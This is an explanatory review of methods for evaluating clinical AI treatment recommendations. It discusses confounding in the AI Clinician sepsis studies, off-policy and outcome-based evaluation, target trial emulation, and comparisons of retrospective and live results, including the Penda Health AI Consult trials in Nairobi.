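The best-known system that researchers evaluated this way is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It used reinforcement learning, in which software learns which sequences of actions lead to the best results. The AI Clinician learned from patient records rather than by trying treatments on patients. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a later study of the system, the training data came from 17,083 patients in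 MIMIC-III. The software split each stay into four-hour blocks, assigned the patient in each block to one of 750 states, and suggested doses of fluid and a vasopressor with the goal of 90-day survival.

The paper claimed that the estimated value of the AI's choices was "on average reliably higher" than that of the doctors' choices, and that in a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest when the doctors' doses matched the AI's. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care*, a 2020 review, took the mortality finding to suggest that AI dosing could improve outcomes far beyond what a lifetime of clinical experience allows.

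Patients whose doses match a model's recommendations can have lower mortality even when the recommendations are bad. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose their learned policy recommended. The curve was U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the gap was zero. They also got U-shaped curves for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. For vasopressors, they could not tell the three policies apart.

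Confounding by indication explains this result, and the way the doses were grouped contributed to it. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, so mortality rises with distance from a dose of zero. The doses in most categories were tiny compared with the largest doses, so nearly any policy's recommendations were close to zero on the graph.

Jeter and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, criticised the system, reporting that in their analysis a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that this comparison was unfair to the doctors because the weighted estimator evaluates a no-drug policy only on the healthiest patients. They argued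 that the AI Clinician was different because, on average, it recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors gave. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had built their own model from only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments.

The reply shows that the AI Clinician was not simply a no-drug policy, and the smaller dataset makes the critique a poor replication. But neither point restores confidence in the estimate. If the estimator can favour one policy by selecting healthy patients, it may favour another to a lesser degree, and nobody can tell by how much without knowing which patients had high weights.

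Komorowski and colleagues also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment, which is evidence of overlap at single steps. But in the other 237 states 5% or fewer had received it, and the recommended and actual treatments have to match at every step. They also simulated stays under the doctors' policy and obtained a mortality of 22.47%, almost exactly the real 22.5%. This shows that the model could reproduce mortality under the doctors' policy, but the disputed claim was about a policy that nobody had followed.

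Sorting patients into states adds uncertainty. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups with a standard clustering program, then repeated the process on the same patients from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices.

The AI Clinician's developers wrote in 2019 that it was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and called for tests on new patients. Three of them also co-authored Gottesman and colleagues' paper.

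### How severity can enter through the outcome

Other methods of off-policy evaluation don't need patients whose treatment matched the AI's recommendations at every step. Fitted Q-evaluation, for example, trains a model to use each patient's condition to predict the eventual outcome of following a policy. It uses all the records, but the accuracy of its estimate depends on the model.

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, tested AI recommendations for drugs that prevent clots after a stroke, using data from a South Korean registry. Importance sampling was useless, even though each patient had only two decision points, because doctors chose some treatments far more often than others. The effective sample size was about 94 out of 44,894 patients (0.21%).

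One version of the analysis using fitted Q-evaluation gave the AI a small advantage over the doctors, with a p-value of 0.0002, which many readers would accept as strong evidence. The score depended on how disabled patients were three months later, which depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. Rhee therefore trained another model to predict each patient's outcome from their condition on arrival, and scored only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. The advantage fell by three quarters, and chance could explain what remained.

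A second analysis, of disability after one year in 35,744 patients, is easier to interpret because less changed between its two versions. The AI's advantage was 0.0133 when the score compared each patient with the average, and −0.0004 when it compared them with their own predicted outcome. In theory, this adjustment should make no difference, since the AI and the doctors start with the same patients and the same predictions. The drop therefore suggests that treating less ill patients had inflated the AI's advantage in the first version. The prediction could also have absorbed some of the drugs' real effect, but Rhee estimates that it absorbed only about a quarter.

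The study has one author, who works for an AI company, and uses one registry, so others should repeat it. Any team that reports an outcome-based advantage could easily run the check.

### Sepsis advice in ordinary and complex cases

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) combined an outcome-based evaluation with an experiment on doctors. Its AI also advises on fluids and vasopressors every four hours. It finds the 100 most similar patient records in MIMIC-IV, groups them by which of twelve treatment plans each patient received, and recommends the plan with the lowest death rate. Confounding can therefore affect the advice as well as the evaluation. If doctors gave less treatment to patients who looked well, a plan with less treatment may have the lowest death rate for that reason alone. Choosing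 records with similar SOFA scores, a measure of organ failure, reduced this risk, but the score doesn't capture everything a doctor sees.

They used a weighted estimator to evaluate the advice on 6,928 patients whom the AI had not seen in training. Survival scored +15 points and death −15, with small adjustments as the SOFA score changed. They capped the largest 0.1% of weights to keep a few patients from dominating the result. They also gave treatments the AI did not recommend a small probability instead of zero, so that a patient was not excluded because a single treatment differed from the AI's advice.

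Overall, the AI's policy scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' decisions. The team then looked separately at four overlapping groups of complex cases.

| Patients | Number | AI's value minus doctors' | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,928 | +2.97 | 1.22 to 4.61 |
| Abnormal results in at least five body systems | 1,465 | −2.98 | −6.24 to 1.38 |
| Many plausible treatments | 1,104 | −1.70 | −4.97 to 3.72 |
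| Widely differing plausible treatments | 2,767 | −1.43 | −4.21 to 1.83 |
| High SOFA score | 1,819 | +2.37 | −1.28 to 5.37 |

The AI did worse than the doctors in three of the four groups, but the interval for every complex group includes zero, so the AI could have been better or worse than the doctors in any of those groups. In the abstract, "significantly worse" performance in complex cases means worse than the AI's performance in other cases. That difference was statistically significant for patients with many abnormal results and for those with widely differing options.

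Some of the apparent overall gain may also be due to confounding. Survival and death are 30 points apart, so a difference of 2.97, if it came entirely from survival, would mean roughly ten fewer deaths per 100 patients. That would be a surprisingly large benefit from adjusting fluids and vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues noted in 2019 that randomised trials of different blood pressure targets in sepsis had found no difference in mortality.

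The low values in complex cases could also be partly an artefact. Doctors agreed with the AI less often in these cases, so there is less data to estimate from, and their unrecorded judgement probably matters more.

The team could also use the experiment as a check. Between October and December 2025, 228 American critical care physicians read descriptions of complex cases based on six real patients and chose a treatment for the next four hours. Five sepsis specialists had already rated each case's 14 to 16 options on a scale of 1 to 7, without seeing the AI's output. A choice was "optimal" if it had the highest rating for that case, and up to four options could tie.

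Each physician received one of three kinds of AI advice, and no advice on one randomly chosen case. The last column shows how often a physician who always followed the advice would have made an optimal choice.

| Advice | Optimal choices | If always followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

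The panel judged the AI's single recommendation to be right less often than the choices of physicians working alone. This fits the low estimated values in complex cases, and the two results have different weaknesses, since the values depend on deaths in confounded records and the ratings depend on the opinions of five people. But the experiment had only six cases, which the team chose for their complexity, partly using criteria based on the AI's own output.

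Physicians who saw the single recommendation did much better than the recommendation itself, and better than physicians who were shown which options to avoid. They also did better than physicians without advice, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077), so the study doesn't establish that the AI helped.

Sivaraman and colleagues think the physicians adapted poor advice instead of accepting or ignoring it. With poor advice, 38.8% of physicians chose a plan one step away from the recommendation (such as the same fluids with a different vasopressor decision), compared with 25.5% without advice. These neighbouring plans were optimal far more often than plans further away. With good advice, the share choosing a neighbouring plan fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. The team added this analysis after collecting the data, so the explanation is plausible but needs a separate test. The advice also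 made physicians more likely to choose exactly what the AI recommended, whether or not it was good, which is some sign of overreliance.

The retrospective value of 2.97 estimates what would happen if doctors carried out the AI's recommendation every time. In the experiment, physicians who saw a single recommendation chose exactly that plan in only 26.8% of decisions.

### Imitating a trial with old records

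A randomised trial avoids confounding by indication because it assigns treatments at random. When a trial isn't possible, researchers can use target trial emulation, which means designing the trial they would have liked to run and imitating it as closely as the records allow. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether amoxicillin works as well as ceftriaxone for moderately severe pneumonia.

| | Target trial | Emulation from records |
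|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults with moderately severe pneumonia and no penicillin allergy | The same, identified from admission notes and allergy lists |
| Treatments | Amoxicillin or ceftriaxone | The first antibiotic the doctor ordered |
| Assignment | Random | The doctor's choice, with adjustment for age, severity, other illnesses and so on |
| Start of follow-up | Moment of randomisation | Moment of the first order |
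| Outcome | Death within 30 days | The same, from hospital files and a death registry |

Writing out both columns helps researchers avoid mistakes of their own making. A common one is to define treatment by something that happens after it starts. Suppose doctors plan a seven-day course for 100 patients, 10 of whom die during the first week and 5 afterwards. If the researchers count only patients who completed the course, they will find 5 deaths among 90 patients, or 5.6%, when the true rate is 15%. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because nobody could die during that week and still be counted. *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* (Hansford, McAuley and Cashin, 2025) cites a sample of 200 observational drug studies from 2022, 70% of which had at least one bias introduced by their design.

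To evaluate an AI, the hospital could compare the strategy "give whatever the AI recommends" with "give whatever the doctor chooses". Patients whose first antibiotic matched the AI's recommendation would represent the AI strategy, weighted to resemble everyone in the study. When there is one decision per patient, this is the same as importance sampling, except that the patients, starting time and outcome are stated explicitly.

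The TARGET statement, published in *JAMA* and *The BMJ* in September 2025, sets out how to report an observational study that emulates a target trial. *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, by Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, explains its 21-item checklist. Authors must describe each part of the target trial alongside how they emulated it, state the assumptions they need because nobody randomised the patients, and report how much the result changes under other reasonable choices. They should also avoid the phrase "emulated trial", because readers could think a real trial took place.

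TARGET would improve many outcome-based studies of AI, particularly by requiring authors to state the assumption of no unmeasured confounding so that readers can question it. But it covers only designs that imitate a trial with separate groups and adjust for differences between them at the start. Like any reporting guideline, it also can't make a study valid. A study that follows every item can still be wrong if, for example, doctors gave ceftriaxone to patients who looked worse in ways that nobody recorded.

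### When the outcome reveals a good dose

Outcomes are a much better reference when doctors can try several doses on the same patient and quickly measure the effect. Warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, is a good example. Too little allows clots and too much causes bleeding, and the right dose varies several-fold between people. Doctors start with an estimate, measure how long the blood takes to clot, and adjust the dose until this time stays within a target range. The record then contains a dose that worked for that patient.

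Researchers can give an AI only the information available on the first day, ask it to predict the eventual stable dose, and measure the error. If a patient settled on 5 mg a day, a prediction of 5.5 mg is close and 10 mg is dangerous. They can score the doctor's first guess against the same reference to see whether the AI or the doctor was closer. This is possible because the patient tried other doses and blood tests measured the effect of each one.

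Even the stable warfarin dose is an incomplete reference. It is missing for patients who bled, died or moved away before their dose stabilized, and these may be the patients whose doses were hardest to predict. It also doesn't show whether warfarin was the right drug.

Researchers can sometimes use pharmacology to estimate an outcome that the record lacks. The amount of vancomycin in the blood is roughly proportional to the dose if the patient's kidney function is steady. If 1,000 mg twice a day produced two thirds of the target exposure, 1,500 mg twice a day would have been about right, and researchers can score an AI against that dose even if the patient never received it.

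Patient outcomes are also easier to use as the reference when the AI manages blood sugar. Gottesman and colleagues contrast sepsis, where the outcome comes after up to 20 decisions, with diabetes, where each decision can be judged by whether blood sugar stayed in range. Researchers then don't need to find patients whose treatment matched the AI's recommendations for an entire hospital stay.

All these references use a measurement in place of the outcome patients care about, so their validity depends on how closely the two are linked. The link between clotting tests and bleeding is well established for warfarin, but such links are often weaker in intensive care. Komorowski and colleagues chose 90-day survival as the AI Clinician's goal because treatments that improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels in the short term have sometimes led to more deaths.

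### How rarely studies use outcomes

Few studies of LLMs use patient outcomes. Kaul and Khurshid started from a systematic review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of LLMs, 789 of which at least nominally involved planning or recommending treatment. They sorted these by what the researchers had scored the LLMs' answers against.

| Reference | Studies |
|---|---|
| Opinion of clinicians or other experts | 399 |
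| Guidelines | 303 |
| Patient outcomes in observational records | 47 |
| Patient outcomes in randomised trials | 4 |
| Drug labels | 4 |
| Other or unclear | 32 |
| Total | 789 |

Of the 789 studies, 702 (89%) used guidelines or opinion as the reference, and 51 (about 6%) used patient outcomes. Kaul and Khurshid classed 180 of the 789 as tests of treatment decisions that other teams could reuse. Sixteen of these used outcomes, none from a randomised trial. An LLM did the initial sorting from titles and abstracts, with manual checks, so some studies are probably misclassified, but the gap between 702 and 51 is too large for a few errors to matter.

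Kaul and Khurshid argue that scoring an AI against human opinion can never show that it is more accurate than the humans, and that medical AI should eventually help to write guidelines instead of only citing them. They propose training AI on long-term patient records and testing it mainly against the results of randomised trials. Where there is no trial, they would test it against target trial emulations based on records not used in training.

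Their criticism of opinion as a reference is sound, but confounding limits how well patient records can replace it. Records can show that a patient died after receiving a drug, but whether another drug would have saved them has to be estimated, and the estimate can be further from the truth than a competent panel's opinion. Kaul and Khurshid recommend a dataset of about 400,000 critical care patients, which would greatly reduce random error but not confounding. If the example of the useless drug had 200,000 patients instead of 200, the death rates would still be 34% and 16%. An AI trained on those records without adjustment for severity would learn to withhold treatment from the people who most need it, as Gottesman and colleagues saw when their software recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients.

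Testing against randomised trials is the stronger part of the proposal. One test is to have the AI predict a trial's result, though an LLM's training data may include the published result. Another is to reuse the trial's patient records. Suppose a trial assigned 2,000 patients at random to drug A or drug B, and an AI given their files from the first day recommends A for 800 and B for 1,200. By chance, about half of each group received the recommended drug, which gives about 1,000 matching patients. If 10% of them died, compared with 14% of everyone assigned to A and 12% of everyone assigned to B, that is some evidence that the AI can identify which drug is better for which patient. Because the drugs were assigned at random, severity cannot explain the difference, but with these numbers chance still could.

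Researchers can use patient outcomes from trials as the reference only for treatments the trials compared, and only for the kinds of patient who took part. Trials often exclude people who are very old or have several illnesses, and these are the patients doctors most need advice about. Researchers also can't tell from the trial records whether the AI would have chosen better than a doctor, because no doctor chose the drug.

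## How retrospective results compare with tests in live care

The hospital would learn most about its antibiotic AI by letting doctors use it and tracking how their patients do. But a live test costs far more than a test on old records, and bad advice could harm patients. Managers would therefore like to know whether good retrospective results predict good results in live care. Little evidence exists because researchers seldom test the same system both ways. Each study below examines part of the relationship between a system's score on old records and patients' outcomes.

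### Radiotherapy plans for past and future patients

A radiotherapy plan sets out how much radiation the tumour and the organs around it will receive. In 2021, researchers at Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto tested software that generates these plans for prostate cancer. The software finds which of 99 earlier patients had scans most like the new patient's and bases a plan on theirs. According to Temerty Medicine's *AI Outperforms Humans in Creating Cancer Treatments* (2021), the treating oncologists compared the software's plan with a radiation therapist's plan for each of 100 patients, without knowing which was which.

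Some of these patients had already finished treatment, so the choice could not affect them. The others were about to start and would receive whichever plan the oncologist chose. The oncologists chose the machine's plan for 83% of the first group and 61% of the second (p = 0.02, according to Hospital Healthcare). The combined figure of 72% implies about 50 patients in each group, so the true drop could be from about 5 to 39 percentage points.

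The researchers, quoted in AuntMinnie's *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?*, mainly blame a change in the physicians' "perception and preference" towards machine learning. This is hard to reconcile with the blinding, since oncologists who can't identify the machine's plan can't rate it lower because a machine made it. Perhaps the oncologists had learned to recognise the machine's style, or looked for different things in a plan that a patient would actually receive. The two groups also consisted of different patients, though their demographics and disease were similar.

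Neither phase measured cures or side effects, so the study can't show which set of choices was better. The oncologists may have been more careful when a patient's treatment was at stake, or only more conservative. The 61% figure is the better predictor of how often doctors would use the software. The retrospective phase correctly showed that oncologists would favour the machine in most cases, but it overstated how often. The centre later adopted the software for most of its prostate cancer patients. Building it had taken about six months, and the staff took more than two years to become comfortable with it.

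### A lung cancer team that knew about the comparison

Doctors may also decide differently when they know they will be compared with an AI. Viculin, Vrdoljak and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making*, tested this at a hospital in Split, Croatia. They used 50 cases that the lung cancer team had discussed before hearing of the study and 50 that it discussed afterwards. Two LLMs, GPT-5-Thinking and a DeepSeek model, read the reports prepared for each meeting and made recommendations. Two cancer specialists from other hospitals then graded the team's and the models' recommendations from 1 to 5, without labels showing the source.

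| Average grade | Before the team knew | After the team knew |
|---|---|---|
| Team's decision, overall | 4.14 | 4.34 |
| GPT-5-Thinking, treatment | 4.82 | 4.46 |
| GPT-5-Thinking, overall usefulness | 4.82 | 4.50 |
| DeepSeek, treatment | 4.18 | 4.20 |

The team's grade rose slightly, but the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Viculin and colleagues conclude that knowing about the comparison did not change the quality of the decisions, but these data can't establish that. The confidence intervals range from a tiny fall to a rise of nearly half a point. They also graded only quality, so the team could have started choosing different treatments of equal merit without the study detecting it.

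GPT-5-Thinking's treatment grade fell by 0.36, although the model and its instructions stayed the same. The second group of patients may have been harder to treat, or the specialists may have graded them more strictly. In either case, the small rise in the team's grade could understate the team's improvement. The grades were also unreliable, with a kappa of only 0.17 between the two specialists' grades for the team before they discussed their differences.

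The paper reports that GPT-5-Thinking outscored the team in both halves, but it compares an average of three separate grades for the AI with a single overall grade for the team. The AI's grade for overall usefulness is closer to what the team was graded on, and on that measure its lead shrank from 0.68 to 0.16. The second half was not a test of the AI in live care either, because the team never saw its recommendations.

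### What silent deployment adds

Silent deployment also hides the AI's output, but it runs the AI on live data as patients arrive. Yousef and colleagues say it can test whether the software works reliably, how quickly it answers, whether it can read the hospital's data, and how accurate it is on new cases. It can't show whether doctors would take the advice or work faster, or whether patients would do better.

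Like a study of old records, a silent trial does not show how a patient would have fared on the AI's plan when the doctor chose another. Methods for silent trials also vary. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, cites research that found inconsistent terms and reporting, and no formal guidance for such trials in healthcare.

*Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* (Theilen, Huhle and colleagues, 2026) is unusually clear about these limits. It describes a planned study of an AI that recommends ventilator settings, such as the oxygen level and the size of each breath. The AI learned from the records of 10,057 intensive care stays in three public databases. The team plans to run it silently for 530 patients in four intensive care units in Germany, Spain and Poland.

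The main measure is the percentage of time that each of the clinicians' settings is within the range the AI recommends. If the AI recommends 10 to 14 breaths a minute all day, and the ventilator is set to 12 for 18 hours and 16 for the other six, agreement on that setting is 75%. A wider range would raise agreement without improving the advice, so readers will need to know how wide the ranges were.

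Theilen and colleagues use agreement as a reference that reflects routine practice, "not as a measure of correctness". They note that guidelines leave many ventilator settings to the clinician, and that clinicians often depart from the guidelines anyway. They do not consider complete agreement desirable, because the AI's advice may be safer in some of the mismatches. They use "validation" to mean only showing that the AI gives stable and plausible advice on live data, and leave the question of patient benefit to later trials.

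This avoids the mistake the promoters of Watson for Oncology made with concordance. But the protocol sets no threshold for success, so no level of agreement would count as failure. If the AI matched the clinicians only 20% of the time, the team could still suggest that it was ahead of current practice. Having specialists review a random sample of matches and mismatches would help settle whether it was.

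The team also plans to compare deaths and days off the ventilator between patients with high and low agreement. It rightly calls this analysis exploratory, because it is open to the same confounding as the AI Clinician's mortality figures.

### An AI assistant in Nairobi's clinics

The closest thing to a full comparison comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, used GPT-4o, a now outdated model, to check each patient's record as the clinician filled it in. It showed a green tick if it found no problems, a yellow bell for advice the clinician could open or ignore, and a red pop-up for serious concerns, which the clinician had to acknowledge.

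Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report a quality-improvement study of nearly 40,000 visits in live care. Penda had randomly chosen which clinicians got the assistant, but the main measure resembled those in retrospective studies, because independent physicians checked the notes for errors afterwards. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then ran a cluster-randomised trial of an almost identical tool. The trial randomised patients in groups, one for each clinician, instead of individually.

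| | Quality-improvement study | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2025 | 30 January to 18 April | 22 April to 16 July |
| Clinicians | 106 | 103 |
| Main measure | Errors that physicians found in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Treatment plans | 12.7% fewer errors with the AI | Odds of a better rating 1.71 times as high with the AI |
| Patients' outcomes | Not feeling better after 8 days: 3.8% with the AI, 4.3% without | Treatment failure: 2.2% with the AI, 2.0% without |

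In the first study, the published figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the AI and 49% with it. The physicians didn't know which clinicians had the assistant. But the assistant encouraged clinicians to write longer notes, which by the end averaged about 600 characters compared with 490, so a clinician who gave the same care but described it better could have scored higher. The physicians also often disagreed about whether a visit contained a treatment error (kappa 0.22). OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

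The trial had a different funder, the Gates Foundation, and a separate panel of six Kenyan family physicians. This panel also rated the treatment plans higher when clinicians had the AI, so the trial reproduced the improvement in written plans. The main outcome was treatment failure, which researchers assessed by phoning patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. This happened to 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the AI and 94 of 4,654 whose clinicians did not.

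The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the AI, but after adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction changed because the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group. The confidence interval ranges from a large benefit to a small harm, so the trial did not establish whether the AI helped or harmed patients.

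Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. If failures fell by only 13%, as treatment errors did in the earlier study, a trial would need roughly 130,000 patients to detect the change reliably. The results of the two studies are therefore compatible. Together they provide good evidence that the assistant improved treatment plans as judged by physicians, but they do not establish whether patients recovered any better.

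In the first study, Penda also ran the assistant silently for clinicians who didn't have access to it. Staff reported five safety events in that group, and in three of them, a hidden red alert might have prevented the lapse if shown. One was the death of a young adult with chest pain. Cases like this make silent deployment ethically awkward, and *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, notes that it complicates informed consent. But three similar events, including the death of an infant, occurred among patients whose clinicians had the assistant but missed its warnings or didn't act on them. Early in the study, the software did not display red alerts reliably. Counting hidden alerts shows how many chances there were to prevent harm, but not how often clinicians would have acted on the alerts.

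### Where the benefit can disappear

A promising retrospective result can shrink in live care for several reasons, each needing a different remedy. Suppose the hospital's panel preferred the antibiotic AI's plan to the doctor's for 150 of the 1,000 patients. The table uses invented numbers to show how few of those 150 might benefit if the AI were used in live care.

| | Patients left | Reason for the loss |
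|---|---|---|
| The panel prefers the AI's plan | 150 | |
| The AI's plan really is better | 100 | Weak reference |
| The AI gives the same advice in time, using live data | 80 | Cleaner data in the retrospective study |
| The doctor follows the advice | 40 | Doctors' responses |
| The better plan changes the patient's outcome | 4 | Outcomes that don't depend on the plan |

These figures cover only good advice. Any patients harmed because a doctor followed bad advice would reduce the benefit further.

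Experts' preferences are a weak reference if they are a poor guide to which plan is better. The 22-point drop in Toronto shows that these preferences can depend on whether a real patient will receive the plan. The hospital could test this by having its specialists judge some plans for new patients before treatment starts and checking whether the AI does as well as it did on old files.

Live data can be worse than the data in a retrospective study, or arrive later. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 paper on evaluating medical AI, also mentions time pressure and interruptions. The lung cancer study used unedited reports, but only from patients with complete documentation. At Penda, the assistant slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. A study of the finished notes would have scored the AI's late advice as if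 it had arrived in time. Timing was also a weakness of the first Epic sepsis model. Silent deployment can reveal these problems if researchers record when each answer arrives and score the AI the same way as in the retrospective study.

Clinicians may also ignore good advice. In the trial, the panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20% of the alerts fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all, and the panel thought their response was justified in only 28% of cases.

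Training can help clinicians act on an assistant's warnings. In the first month of the quality-improvement study, clinicians with the assistant left serious ("red") warnings unresolved almost as often as those who couldn't see them. Penda then began coaching clinicians and showing them how they compared with their colleagues. By the end, clinicians with the assistant left a red warning unresolved in about 20% of visits, compared with 40% for the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 12.7% afterwards. Penda had also made the software faster in the meantime, so coaching may not explain all of the improvement.

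Doctors' responses can also make live results better than expected from the AI's own score, and a test of the AI alone can't predict whether those responses will improve or worsen results. In the sepsis experiment described earlier, physicians who saw a single recommendation made good choices more often than the AI did.

Finally, a better plan may not change what happens to the patient. In the Kenyan trial, about 98% of patients treated without the AI had no treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. Many infections clear up whatever the doctor prescribes, and clearer follow-up instructions may be worthwhile even if they make no difference to outcomes within two weeks.

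Some outcomes can make worse care look better. In the quality-improvement study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. If clinicians were judged by how many patients sought care elsewhere, one who rightly refused to prescribe an antibiotic for a cold could look worse than one who prescribed it.

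A live test is more likely to give a clear answer if it measures something close to what the AI changes. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) applications for use in cancer pathways* describes a trial of software that plans brachytherapy, in which doctors place a radiation source inside the prostate. The software's plans were not inferior to manual ones in the radiation dose measured at implantation and 30 days later, and they took less time to make. *Recent trends of artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* describes SHIELD-RT, a study in which an algorithm used health records to identify radiotherapy patients who needed more attention, and acute care visits fell. For its antibiotic AI, the hospital could measure how often patients' first antibiotic is active against their bacterium, and how often they receive a needlessly broad one. Neither measure would prove that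 patients live longer, but a trial could detect a change in either one with far fewer patients than it would need for a change in deaths.
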